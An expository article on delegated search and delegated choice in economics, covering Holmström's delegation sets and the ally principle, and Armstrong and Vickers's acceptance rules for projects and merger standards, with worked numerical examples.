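# Delegated search and the design of acceptance rules for an informed agent's proposals

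## The problem: an agent who knows the options and a principal who can only accept or refuse

Delegated search, or delegated choice, is a problem in economic theory and theoretical computer science. A principal must settle on one option but cannot see which options exist. An agent can see them, but his interests differ from hers, and she cannot pay him for proposing a good one. She can only commit in advance to a rule for which proposals she will accept. For instance, companies that want to merge work out possible structures for the deal and submit one to a regulator, who can approve or reject it. Researchers study which rule the principal should choose and how much she loses compared with searching for herself.

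The subject goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's doctoral work in the 1970s. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) moved it to a setting where the agent picks from separate projects that only he knows. Computer scientists took it up after *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) compared the principal's result with what she could get by searching on her own. The basic set-up has changed little since then. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that the principal can neither pay the agent nor look for options herself.

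### Why the principal cannot pay for a good proposal

The assumption about money rules out only payments that vary with what the agent proposes, so he can still receive a salary or a flat fee. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, write that the principal cannot commit to "contingent transfers".

Amador and Bagwell (2021), in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers*, study a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs. Their first reason for leaving out payments is that regulators often have no legal authority to tax or subsidise the firms they oversee. Approving or refusing a proposal requires neither that authority nor a budget. A regulator could also try to move money by letting the firm charge its customers a fixed access fee, but even a small fee can shut out poorer customers, which is awkward where everyone is supposed to get the service.

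Research funders have money to give but have difficulty specifying what it is for. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes grants as upfront payments without contractible goals, meaning goals precise enough to write into a contract. Nobody can say beforehand what open-ended research will find or what the finding will be worth. When success is easy to define, a funder can pay for it, as with the Wolfskehl Prize, which was announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and went to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Ordinary grants work differently, and US rules reinforce the difference. The eCFR's *Policy guide*, part of the online code of federal regulations, bars grant recipients from earning or keeping a profit on federal money unless the terms of the award explicitly allow it.

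The case is less clear-cut inside firms, since a company can pay its managers bonuses and many do. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) argues that firms still use such pay sparingly, and for good reason. An employee has several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard, and a strong reward for the easy ones draws effort away from the rest or encourages manipulation. At the bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to sell more products opened accounts for customers without telling them. Armstrong and Vickers give the same reason for leaving bonuses out in the 2008 working paper that preceded their article. In one of their examples, a chief executive who cares about shareholder value lets a junior manager choose an investment project, and the manager gets private benefits from some projects but not others.

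Holmström had encountered a problem of this kind before he became an economist. As a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, he visited its factories to collect data for a model to help headquarters decide where to invest. The factory staff knew their own plans far better than headquarters did, and they wanted to know which numbers to give him to get those plans funded.

A principal who cannot use pay to influence an agent sometimes has tools other than refusal. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, point out that an organisation can make some requests tiresome without forbidding them, for example by demanding more paperwork from a manager who asks for a bigger budget. The basic model leaves out such tools and allows the principal only to accept or refuse, which describes some regulators fairly accurately but simplifies how most firms work.

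### Values and the order of events

An option is worth x to the principal and y to the agent. When there are several options, option i has the values xᵢ and yᵢ. If the agent proposes nothing, or the principal refuses the proposal, things stay as they are and both get 0.

Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The principal announces her acceptance set, the set of proposals that she promises to accept.
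2. Chance determines which options exist and what each is worth to either party. The agent sees all of this and the principal sees none of it.
3. The agent proposes one option, or nothing.
4. The principal checks the proposal. If it lies in the acceptance set she accepts it, and otherwise she refuses.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg call this procedure a single-proposal mechanism. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sequence of commitment, observation and reply for a wider class of procedures. The sequence favours the agent in one respect, because he picks his proposal after seeing both the rule and the options, whereas the principal has to write the rule without seeing the options.

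Step 4 assumes that the principal can tell what a proposal is worth when she sees it. Armstrong and Vickers require only that both parties know equally much about the project when it is chosen, so x and y can be expected payoffs, with the outcome still uncertain. The agent also cannot make options up. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, if the principal selects an option the agent never found, nothing is adopted and the agent is penalized.

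The principal can judge the option the agent proposes, but she cannot see the others he found. When he proposes a mediocre option, she cannot tell whether it was the best he had or whether he passed over a much better one because it suited him less.

### What the principal knows, and what to measure her against

At step 1, the principal knows the *distribution* of the options' values, meaning which values are possible and how probable each one is. In some versions she also knows exactly how many options the agent will examine, but in Armstrong and Vickers's version she knows only how probable each number is. The *expectation* of a distribution is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a project worth 10 with probability 1/2 and otherwise worth nothing has an expected value of 5.

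Most of the models assume *independence* between options, meaning that learning the value of one gives no information about the others. They usually don't assume that the two values of a single option are independent. Abdi and colleagues let these values, x and y, depend on each other in any way, so their model includes the case where the agent likes an option more the worse it is for the principal.

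The agent makes a *best response*, the proposal that gives him the most under the announced rule and with the options he actually has. Suppose the only option is worth 1 to the principal and 0 to the agent. He loses nothing by staying silent, so silence is a best response whatever rule she announces, and if ties are broken against her, she gets nothing. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (2026) uses this example to explain why its model makes every option worth strictly more than 0 to the agent, so that he always prefers an acceptable proposal to none.

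The principal's result needs something to stand next to. The usual choice is the *full-information benchmark*, the expected value of her favourite option if she could see every option herself. In symbols, with n options, it is

E[max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)],

where E stands for expectation and max for the largest of the values. Note that the maximum comes first and the average second: she picks the best option in each case that might arise, and the benchmark averages over the cases. Kleinberg and Kleinberg picture her investing the same effort in the search as the agent does, so the comparison does not credit her with options that he would never have found.

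Because the principal cannot search for herself, there may be no acceptance rule that reaches this benchmark. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare it to the optimum in the study of approximation algorithms, which may be impractical to reach but still shows how far a practical method falls short. In their annotated reading list, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) call the benchmark "first-best". Confusingly, Kleinberg and Kleinberg use "full-information case" for a different situation, in which the principal can work out a proposal's value to the agent as well as to herself.

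### A safe project and an ambitious one

An example with two projects shows the difficulty. A safe project is always available, and is worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent. An ambitious project is available with probability p = 1/2, and is worth 10 to the principal and 1 to the agent. Only the agent finds out whether the ambitious project is available.

With two projects, there are four possible acceptance sets. The table shows what the principal receives under each, with the benchmark in the last row.

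| What the principal accepts | Both projects available | Only the safe one available | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the ambitious project | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the safe project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Full-information benchmark* | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

If the principal accepts anything, the agent always proposes the safe project, which gives him 2 instead of 1. She earns 1 and never learns whether an ambitious project was available. If she accepts only the ambitious project, he proposes it whenever he can, because he prefers 1 to 0. She then gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff is 5. If she could see the options herself, she would take the ambitious project when it was available and the safe one when it was not, for an expected payoff of ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5.

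The missing 0.5 comes entirely from the cases in which only the safe project exists and the principal rejects it. She would like to accept it only in those cases, but she cannot write that into her rule because she cannot tell whether the agent is hiding an ambitious project. Any rule that lets him propose the safe project when he has nothing better also lets him propose it when he has an ambitious one.

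Suppose the values are in dollars and she could pay him a bonus of slightly more than 1 for the ambitious project. He would then propose it whenever it existed and the safe project otherwise, as she would choose herself. She would collect 5.5 on average and pay a little over 0.5 in bonuses, leaving her just under 5. Always refusing the safe project serves her about as well. The two match this closely only because p = 1/2, but the example suggests that refusal can be more effective than it looks.

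*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a blog note prompted by Armstrong and Vickers's work, gives a similar example. One project is always available and is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal. A second is available with probability 0.7 and is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. The principal expects 70 if she accepts only the second project, but gets 10 if she accepts either.

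### Hidden options and hidden effort

Readers who know principal-agent problems probably know a different one, in which the principal cannot see the agent's effort. Holmström's lecture gives the standard version. An employee chooses how hard to work, and his employer observes only the result, which depends on both effort and luck. She therefore offers a contract that pays him according to the result, and she keeps the rest. He dislikes effort, so his pay has to depend on the result to motivate him. But he also dislikes risk, and the more his pay depends on the result, the more it depends on luck. The best contract balances motivating him against exposing him to risk.

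Economists speak of hidden information when one party privately knows something that matters to the other, and of hidden action when one party cannot observe or control what the other does. Carnehl and colleagues apply both terms to grants, since a researcher may know more than the funder about the quality of a proposal, and the funder may be unable to control how the researcher later uses the money. Delegated search in its basic form involves only hidden information, because the agent sees the options without effort or expense and the outcome does not depend on how hard he works.

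An employer who cannot see effort gains from any additional measurement that provides information about it, and Holmström showed that no other measurements are worth adding to the contract. A principal in delegated search, by contrast, gains nothing from measuring the proposal more precisely. In the example, she already knows that the safe project is worth 1 to her, but she cannot tell from this whether an ambitious project was also available.

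The term "moral hazard" can mislead here because it usually refers to hidden effort. Holmström uses it for a contract between parties who have the same information when they sign, while Hajiaghayi and Shin apply it to delegated choice, where the agent knows more than the principal. In practice, hidden effort and hidden information often occur together, since an agent may look at fewer options when searching takes effort.

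## Holmström's model: limiting the decisions an informed agent may take

In Holmström's earlier model, the principal knows every option but not which one suits the circumstances, whereas the principal choosing between a safe and an ambitious project does not know which projects exist. Holmström developed the model in his 1977 doctoral thesis, circulated it in 1980 as a discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*, and published it as a book chapter in 1984.

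A decision in this model is a number d, such as the amount to invest in a new market. The best amount depends on the *state* θ, which could be the strength of demand there. The principal knows only how probable each state is. She first announces a delegation set, the set of decisions the agent may take. The agent then observes the state and takes his favourite decision in the set.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm whose local manager knows a new market better than headquarters does, but wants to build a bigger business there than headquarters would like. Headquarters could cap his budget, but a tight cap keeps him from acting on what he knows about demand, and a loose one lets him overspend.

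### Delegation sets and reporting rules

The principal could also promise a particular decision for each state the agent might report. Armstrong and Vickers explain that this is equivalent to letting the agent choose from a list of permitted decisions.

Suppose headquarters promises to invest 3 million if the manager reports weak demand and 5 million if he reports strong demand. Headquarters does not observe demand, so the manager can make whichever report leads to the amount he prefers. Headquarters would get the same result by letting him choose from the delegation set {3, 5}.

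Conversely, the principal can start from any delegation set, ask the agent to report the state, and promise to take the decision the agent would choose from the set in that state. A truthful report then gets the agent his favourite decision in the set, so he has no reason to lie.

A principal who finds the best delegation set has therefore also found the best *deterministic* rule, meaning one that involves no randomness. Asking the agent more elaborate questions would not help her. The argument assumes she keeps her promise, because otherwise the agent's report is only what economists call cheap talk.

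### The best cap when all states are equally likely

In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal decision is θ and the agent's is θ + b, where the *bias* b is the fixed amount by which his ideal exceeds hers. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and their own ideal.

If the principal gives the agent full discretion, he always takes θ + b, so she loses b². If she ignores him and fixes the decision in advance, her best choice is 1/2, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

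She can do better than either with a cap c. The agent takes his ideal decision, θ + b, as long as it does not exceed the cap, which is the case in states up to c − b. In higher states he takes c. Her expected loss is therefore

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when 1 − c = b. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, and the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³. This holds for b up to 1/2. When b = 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and the agent takes the same decision in every state, so a principal facing a larger bias fixes the decision at 1/2.

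With b = 0.2 the best cap is 0.8. In states below 0.6 the agent takes his own ideal and the principal loses 0.04, the same as under full discretion. In states from 0.6 to 1 he takes 0.8, which is too high for her when θ is below 0.8, exactly right when θ = 0.8 and too low when θ is above 0.8. Her loss in this range averages 0.0133 and never exceeds 0.04, so the cap never leaves her worse off than full discretion would. Her average loss over all states is 0.0293.

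The decision at the cap, 0.8, is also the average of the states in which the cap binds, those from 0.6 to 1. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general condition. If the cap starts to bind at state θ*, then the best cap satisfies

θ* + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ*],

where the right-hand side is the average state, given that the state is at least θ*. When the agent chooses the cap, the principal learns only that the state is θ* or higher, and the cap is the decision she would pick herself on that information.

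No other delegation set does better in this example. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sketches the reason. Whenever the agent gets at least as much as he wants, the principal loses at least b², so she can lose less only by pushing him below his ideal. A single ceiling is the best way to do that. Ball and Gao credit Holmström with first proving this result, whereas Armstrong and Vickers write that he mostly confined himself to intervals and that Melumad and Shibano were the first to calculate optimal sets, in 1991.

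A numerical example shows how a gap in the permitted decisions can hurt the principal. If b = 0.2 and the cap stays at 0.8, but the principal also forbids every decision strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent's ideal decision falls inside the gap for states from 0.2 to 0.4. In the lower half of these states he chooses 0.4, which is closer to what the principal wants, and her average loss there falls from 0.04 to 0.0233. In the upper half he chooses 0.6, and her average loss there rises from 0.04 to 0.0633. Since the two halves are equally likely, her average loss across them rises from 0.04 to 0.0433.

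### Why a closer ally gets more discretion

The best cap, 1 − b, falls as the bias grows. An agent with almost no bias may take nearly any decision, while an agent with a bias of 1/2 has no discretion. The table gives the principal's expected loss for several biases.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.0833 |
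| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.04 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.09 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.16 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.25 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the cap improves little on full discretion. It helps most around b = 0.3, where full discretion is slightly worse for the principal than a fixed decision made without the agent, but capped discretion still reduces the principal's loss by about a third relative to that fixed decision.

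Holmström proved more generally that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's receives more discretion, a result economists later named the *ally principle*. His proof assumes that the delegation set is an interval (an unbroken range of decisions) and that preferences meet some technical conditions. In Ball and Gao's version, the bias can differ from state to state, and the best cap for an informed agent falls if the bias increases in every state.

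The principle also depends on why the principal grants discretion. In Holmström's model she does so to use the agent's information. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who needs someone else's consent, as the US Congress needs the president's signature. The proposer always wants the same outcome and offers a range of options only to avoid a veto. When the two sides are more likely to agree, a veto is less of a threat, and the proposer offers a narrower range.

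### When gaps are better than an interval

In the numerical example, the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 hurt the principal because the agent was as likely to move up to 0.6 as down to 0.4. If the states from 0.2 to 0.3 were more than 1.4 times as likely as those from 0.3 to 0.4, he would move down often enough for the gap to help her.

The general condition uses the *density* f of the state, which measures how likely the states around each point are, and its slope f′. A narrow gap of width 2g changes the principal's average loss in the affected states by approximately

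(g²/3) × (1 + b f′/f).

This is negative when f′/f is below −1/b, and the gap then helps. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao therefore assume that f′/f stays above −1/b everywhere, which ensures that an interval is best for an informed agent. With b = 0.2, the density may fall by up to about 39% over each tenth of the range before gaps become worthwhile. A smaller bias permits a steeper fall. Martimort and Semenov had already found a sufficient condition on the distribution in 2006.

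Gaps can also help when every state is equally likely, if the two parties respond to the state differently, a possibility Melumad and Shibano studied. Suppose the agent's ideal decision is θ and the principal's is 3θ − 1, where a negative decision could mean cutting an existing budget. Both want 1/2 when θ is 1/2. The principal wants a higher decision than the agent does in higher states and a lower one in lower states, so from her point of view he underreacts to what he sees.

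A cap would only make him more timid in high states, and a floor would do the same in low ones. The best interval therefore gives him full discretion, and her expected loss is 1/3. If she instead offers only two decisions, −0.25 and 1.25, he takes −0.25 in states below 1/2 and 1.25 in states above it, and her expected loss falls to 0.1875. He never gets his ideal decision, since his ideals range from 0 to 1 and both options lie outside that range. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, recover Melumad and Shibano's result that such an extreme pair is optimal when the principal's ideal responds more than twice as strongly to the state as the agent's and the two ideals cross within the range of states.

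Amador and colleagues also solve an example in which the best delegation set has a gap but leaves the agent some freedom on either side of it. The agent's ideal decision is again θ. The principal wants 0 in states below 3/8 and 1 in states above 5/8, and her ideal rises steadily in between. Her best set allows decisions from 0 to about 0.07 and from about 0.93 to 1. She usually wants one extreme or the other, so she rules out the compromises he would otherwise choose.

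Alonso and Matouschek found a single test that covers both reasons for a gap. For each state θ, they subtract the average of the principal's ideal decisions over all states up to θ from the agent's ideal decision at θ, then multiply the difference by the probability that the state is at most θ. They call this product the *backward bias*, T(θ). *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their finding that where T is strictly convex (its slope keeps increasing), the best delegation set contains an unbroken interval of decisions, a single decision or none.

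The two conditions found earlier are special cases of one test, the sign of the second derivative of T. For a constant bias b, this derivative is f + b f′, which is positive exactly when f′/f is above −1/b. When the states are equally likely and the principal's ideal decision responds a times as strongly as the agent's, it is 2 − a, which is negative when a exceeds 2.

*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that, in the extreme case where the agent's preferences do not depend on the state, letting him choose from an interval reveals none of his information, because he always picks the same decision. Gaps in the permitted set are also useful when the agent must first spend effort to learn the state, since they can give him more reason to learn it.

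### Why the ally principle can fail

When the principal sets a cap, one number determines the agent's discretion, and lowering the cap always reduces it. Sets with gaps cannot always be ranked by how much discretion they allow. The principal must choose where to place the permitted decisions and how far apart to space them, and the best sets for two different agents may overlap without either containing the other.

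A case with two states illustrates this. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) analyses the wider family, which keeps Holmström's squared losses and constant bias but allows only finitely many, equally likely states. Let the state be 0 or 1, and let the principal's ideal decision equal the state. If the bias b is at most 1/2, she offers {0, 1} and loses nothing. In state 0 the agent's ideal decision is b, which is at least as close to 0 as to 1.

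At b = 0.6 this no longer works, because the agent in state 0 would take 1. The principal does best to raise both decisions and offer {0.1, 1.1}. In state 0 the agent's ideal, 0.6, is then halfway between them, and by assumption he breaks the tie in her favour and takes 0.1. In state 1 he takes 1.1. She loses 0.01 in either state, compared with 0.25 if she fixed the decision at 1/2. At b = 0.8 the best set is {0.3, 1.3}, with a loss of 0.09.

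The principal does worse as the bias grows, but the delegation set does not shrink. It still contains two decisions, 1 apart, and the higher one exceeds anything the principal would want. Anesi and Seidmann show that this pattern holds for any finite number of states. In the range of biases where delegation is useful but cannot give the principal everything she wants, a small increase in bias generally raises every permitted decision.

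They use juries as an illustration. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may be tempted to compromise by convicting on a lesser one. Judges therefore instruct them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. This instruction removes the compromise verdict, much as a gap removes the middle decisions.

According to Armstrong and Vickers, Alonso and Matouschek found an even more serious failure of the ally principle. When the best delegation set is not an interval, the principal may do best to give an agent less discretion than she would give another agent whose preferences are further from hers. The ally principle is therefore safest as a claim about caps and other intervals, the case for which Holmström proved it.

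### Lotteries over decisions

The equivalence between delegation sets and reporting rules holds only for rules that involve no randomness. The principal could instead let the agent choose among lotteries that pick a decision at random. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) notes that most of the literature excludes such lotteries, with Kováč and Mylovanov's 2009 article among the exceptions.

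With squared losses, a lottery with average decision m and variance v (the average squared distance from m) gives the principal an expected loss of (m − θ)² + v and the agent an expected loss of (m − θ − b)² + v. The variance adds the same amount to both losses. Adding variance to high decisions can discourage the agent from choosing them in low states, but whenever he does choose one, the principal's expected loss also rises by v.

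Kováč and Mylovanov showed that, under a condition slightly weaker than Ball and Gao's, an interval is the best of all rules, including random ones. Armstrong and Vickers summarise the broader result that lotteries generally add nothing where an interval is already the best delegation set, but can sometimes help where it is not. A lottery can also arise without a randomising device. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, a president nominates a judge with few published opinions, so the senators voting on the appointment are in effect choosing a lottery over judicial views.

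The case for randomising is stronger when the principal does not know how likely the states are and wants to limit her loss in the worst one. He and colleagues consider b = 1/2, where her loss under the best fixed delegation set can reach 1/4. If she instead fixes the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1, her expected loss is at most 3/16 in every state. The fixed decision limits her loss in low states, and the permitted range does so in high ones.

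### Paperwork as a price

The principal can also discourage a decision by requiring paperwork. Economists call this *money burning* when the effort is pure waste. Ambrus and Egorov mention universities that award small research grants almost automatically but ask for a proposal of a few pages, which puts off people who would barely benefit. Their model lets the principal set a different amount of waste for each decision. A delegation set is a special case, with no waste for permitted decisions and a prohibitive amount for the rest.

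In the uniform example, the principal could require the agent to expend wasted effort that lowers his payoff by 2b for each unit of d. This would offset his preference for higher decisions, so he would choose exactly θ, her ideal, in every state. With b = 0.2, the wasted effort lowers his payoff by 0.2 on average, and he loses another 0.04 because the decision is always below his ideal.

In Ambrus and Egorov's model the principal ends up bearing this burden, because she has to offer a fixed wage high enough for the agent to accept the job. With the cap of 0.8, the agent would lose only 0.0213 on average. The linear charge is therefore better than the cap for the principal only if a given distance from the ideal decision matters about seven and a half times as much to her as to the agent, when both losses are measured in money.

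The principal can do better with a less drastic schedule. Ambrus and Egorov find that in the uniform example, if the decision matters at least as much to the agent as to the principal, the best contract is a cap with no paperwork. If it matters more to her, the best contract imposes no cost on decisions below some threshold, and above it a cost that rises with the decision. The more she cares, the lower the threshold and the closer the decisions come to her ideal.

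The costs need not rise steadily when some states are very unlikely. If middle states are rare, the principal may reset the cost to zero at a decision that is too high for both parties in those states. She accepts a poor outcome in the rare states to keep costs from accumulating in the more likely high states.

Amador and colleagues give conditions under which the principal does not use money burning that lowers both parties' payoffs by the same amount. These conditions cover both the pair of extreme decisions and the set that omits the middle decisions, so those delegation sets remain optimal even if she could burn money by, for example, demanding paperwork.

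### Why the agent has nothing to find

As Armstrong and Vickers point out, every option in Holmström's framework is always feasible. All these versions share this assumption, which limits their use for studying search. The manager may learn that demand is weak, but he never discovers that an investment of 4 million is impossible or finds an option that headquarters had not thought of.

If the principal forbids a decision, the agent will therefore move to a permitted one, which is certain to be available. The principal can anticipate this when choosing the permitted set. A principal who refuses the safe project cannot be sure that another will be available. Kleinberg and Kleinberg draw the same contrast between Holmström's agent, who optimises over a continuous range, and an agent who samples a limited number of separate options. The sampling agent's private information is the list of options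 itself, and a cap on a single number no longer fully describes what the principal should accept.

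## Acceptance sets for proposals: Armstrong and Vickers's model of project choice

In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the agent has a limited number of separate projects, and only he knows what they are. Each project gives him a payoff u and gives the principal v + αu, where v is the part of her payoff unrelated to his interests and α ≥ 0 is the weight she puts on them. In the earlier notation, y = u and x = v + αu. The agent never proposes a project that would hurt him, so only projects with u ≥ 0 matter, but v can be negative.

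Once the agent proposes a project, the principal can check both u and v, but she does not know what else he could have proposed. In Holmström's model, by contrast, she knows the options but not what they are worth. Here she knows only the probability distribution of the number of projects and the joint distribution of u and v. A project's u and v may be correlated, but these values are independent across projects and of the number of projects.

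Checking u can be difficult in practice, since it may include private benefits that a manager would rather not reveal. In a 2009 revision, Armstrong and Vickers added the case of a principal who cannot observe u. The version they published in 2010 also considers a principal who can pay the agent to choose a desirable project, and one who can use more complex schemes than an acceptance set.

### Why a regulator might ignore profits

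The model grew out of a question about merger policy. Many economists want regulators to apply a total-welfare standard, approving a merger if the gain in profits plus the gain to consumers is positive. Most jurisdictions put more weight on consumers, and under a pure consumer-welfare standard regulators block any merger that harms them. In the model, u is the gain in profits and v is the gain to consumers. A regulator who maximizes total welfare has α = 1.

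Suppose a firm can carry out merger A, which raises profits by 6 and costs consumers 2, for a total gain of 4. It may also be able to carry out merger B, which raises profits by 3 and benefits consumers by 5, for a total gain of 8. Both pass a total-welfare test, so a firm that has both available proposes A, the more profitable one. A fails a consumer-welfare test, so under that test the firm proposes B and the total gain is 8 instead of 4. In this case, a regulator who cares equally about profits and consumers does better with a test that ignores profits.

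She does better because the firm has already selected the merger for its profits before she sees it. Armstrong and Vickers credit this argument to earlier work on mergers and quote the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz, who plot profits on the horizontal axis and consumers' gains on the vertical one. Firms always push east, toward higher profits, so a regulator who wants to move north-east, increasing both, may have reason to push north, toward larger gains for consumers.

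The consumer standard risks losing a total gain of 4, because A may be the only merger the firm can carry out. If A is always possible and B is possible with probability p, the expected total gain is 8p under the consumer standard and 4 under the total-welfare standard, so the consumer standard is better only when p is above 1/2.

In some industries the consumer standard would be a poor choice no matter how many mergers were possible. Farrell and Katz observe that if mergers between competitors save only fixed costs, they can only make consumers worse off. A consumer standard would then block all of them, including those that raise total welfare. The example also leaves out that regulators often approve a merger on conditions, such as the sale of some assets.

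### Why the best rule sets a minimum for v

The principal can accept any set of pairs (u, v), not just those defined by these two standards. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best set has a simple form: she accepts a project if v is at least a minimum r(u), which depends on u.

To see why, take all possible projects worth a given amount to the agent, say 5. Suppose v is equally likely to be −2, 0, 1 or 3 for these projects, and the principal accepts those with v equal to 0 or 1. If she instead accepted those with v equal to 1 or 3, she would still accept half of the projects worth 5 to the agent. He doesn't care about v, so he would propose a project worth 5 exactly as often as before, and her average v from these proposals would rise from 0.5 to 2.

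The principal can make the same swap at every level of u. The acceptance set affects the agent's behaviour only through the share of projects accepted at each u, which economists therefore call a sufficient statistic. Whatever share the principal chooses at each u, she should accept the projects with the highest v, which means setting a minimum v for that u.

The argument requires the projects to be independent. If projects with a high v tended to appear with particular alternatives, a swap could change what else the agent could propose, and therefore how often he proposed a project worth 5.

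Such a rule is more flexible than a threshold rule, because the minimum can vary with the agent's gain. The consumer standard sets r(u) = 0 for every u. The total-welfare standard sets r(u) = −u, so consumers may lose as much as the firm gains.

### The trade-off that determines the minimum

Consider a project exactly on the boundary, worth u to the agent and r(u) + αu to the principal, and suppose it is his favourite among the projects she accepts. If she refused it, he would turn to his next-best acceptable project, or to nothing if he had no other. Under the best rule she is indifferent between these outcomes:

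r(u) + αu = the expected value to her of his next-best acceptable project,

counting zero when he has none. If the left side were larger, she should lower the minimum and accept slightly worse projects. If it were smaller, she should raise it.

If the agent sometimes has more than one project, the right side is positive for every u above zero. A project on the boundary is therefore worth a strictly positive amount to the principal, and so are the projects just below it. She refuses the projects below the boundary, even though both parties would gain from them, because the agent may also have a project that is better for her, which he would not propose if she accepted these.

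A principal who accepts every project that benefits her sets r(u) = −αu. If she raises this minimum slightly at some u, she loses almost nothing, because the projects she now refuses are worth almost nothing to her. In return, the agent sometimes switches to another acceptable project, which is worth a positive amount to her on average. Some strictness therefore always benefits her, except when the agent never has a choice of projects.

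By the same reasoning, the principal should be stricter about projects the agent values more. Refusing a project worth 0 to him cannot steer him towards one that is better for her, because no acceptable alternative ranks below it, so r(0) = 0. The more a project is worth to him, the more alternatives rank below it, and the further the minimum rises above −αu. She never accepts a project that harms her if the agent finds projects without effort, but she may if he has to work to find them and needs encouragement.

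A company that followed this advice would reject some investments expected to earn more than its cost of capital, as many companies do. Barry, Carlin and colleagues report in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that nearly 80% of the chief financial officers in their survey data use an elevated hurdle rate, meaning they require a higher return than the cost of capital justifies. This is weak evidence for Armstrong and Vickers's explanation, because Barry and colleagues offer another, that a high hurdle rate can improve a company's bargaining position with the other parties to a project.

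### A case with an exact solution

The condition for the best rule becomes simpler when the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting unrelated events, with average μ. Learning that the agent has one project then gives no information about how many others he has. The expected value to the principal of the agent's next-best acceptable project is therefore W(u), the payoff the principal would expect if the agent's only projects were those worth less than u to the agent. The condition is then r(u) + αu = W(u).

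An exact formula for r(u) requires further assumptions. In one of their examples, Armstrong and Vickers let u be uniform between 0 and 1 and v uniform between −1 and 1, independently of each other. Let α = 0 as well, so that the principal cares only about v. Then r(u) = W(u), and the minimum can be built up from u = 0:

- Moving from u to a slightly higher value u + du brings in one more project with probability μ du.
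- This project is acceptable with probability (1 − r)/2.
- If it is acceptable, the agent proposes it instead of his next-best project. Its average value to the principal is (1 + r)/2, compared with r for the project it replaces, so she gains (1 − r)/2.

Multiplying these together gives

r′(u) = μ(1 − r)²/4, with r(0) = 0,

and the solution is

r(u) = μu/(4 + μu).

With an average of four projects, the principal requires v to be at least 1/3 when u is 1/2, and at least 1/2 when u is 1. When α = 0 and the two values are independent, only the agent's ranking of his projects matters, so the principal's expected payoff would be the same if u had any other continuous distribution instead of the uniform one assumed here.

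Her expected payoff from the whole procedure is W(1) = r(1) = μ/(4 + μ). The table compares it with her payoffs under simpler rules and in the full-information benchmark.

| Average number of projects, μ | Accept whenever v ≥ 0 | Best threshold rule | Best rule, r(u) | Full-information benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
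| 10 | 0.497 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.801 |

If the principal accepts every project that benefits her, extra projects soon stop helping. The agent picks his favourite, but its value to her still averages 1/2 however many he has, so her payoff never exceeds that. A threshold rule avoids this problem. With μ = 4, the best threshold rule requires v to be at least about 0.35. It gives her 98% of the optimal rule's payoff, and she doesn't need to observe u to use it.

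For a regulator with α = 1, the same steps give r′(u) = μ(1 − r)²/4 − 1. When μ = 4, the right side is zero at r = 0, so the minimum starts at zero and stays there. A regulator who wants to maximize total welfare and expects firms to have four possible mergers on average should therefore apply a pure consumer standard. Her expected total gain is 1, compared with 0.838 under the total-welfare standard.

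This exact match occurs only when firms have four possible mergers on average. When the average, μ, is below four, the minimum falls as u rises, so the rule lets a more profitable merger harm consumers to some extent. As μ approaches zero, the best rule approaches the total-welfare standard. When μ is above four, the minimum rises with u, so a more profitable merger must offer consumers more than a less profitable one.

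### When the principal should be stricter

Armstrong and Vickers prove that, under some conditions on the distribution of the number of projects, the principal accepts a larger share of projects when she puts more weight on the agent's interests. This resembles Holmström's ally principle. In a numerical example, she also accepts a larger share when u and v are more positively correlated, because the agent's favourites are then more often good for her as well.

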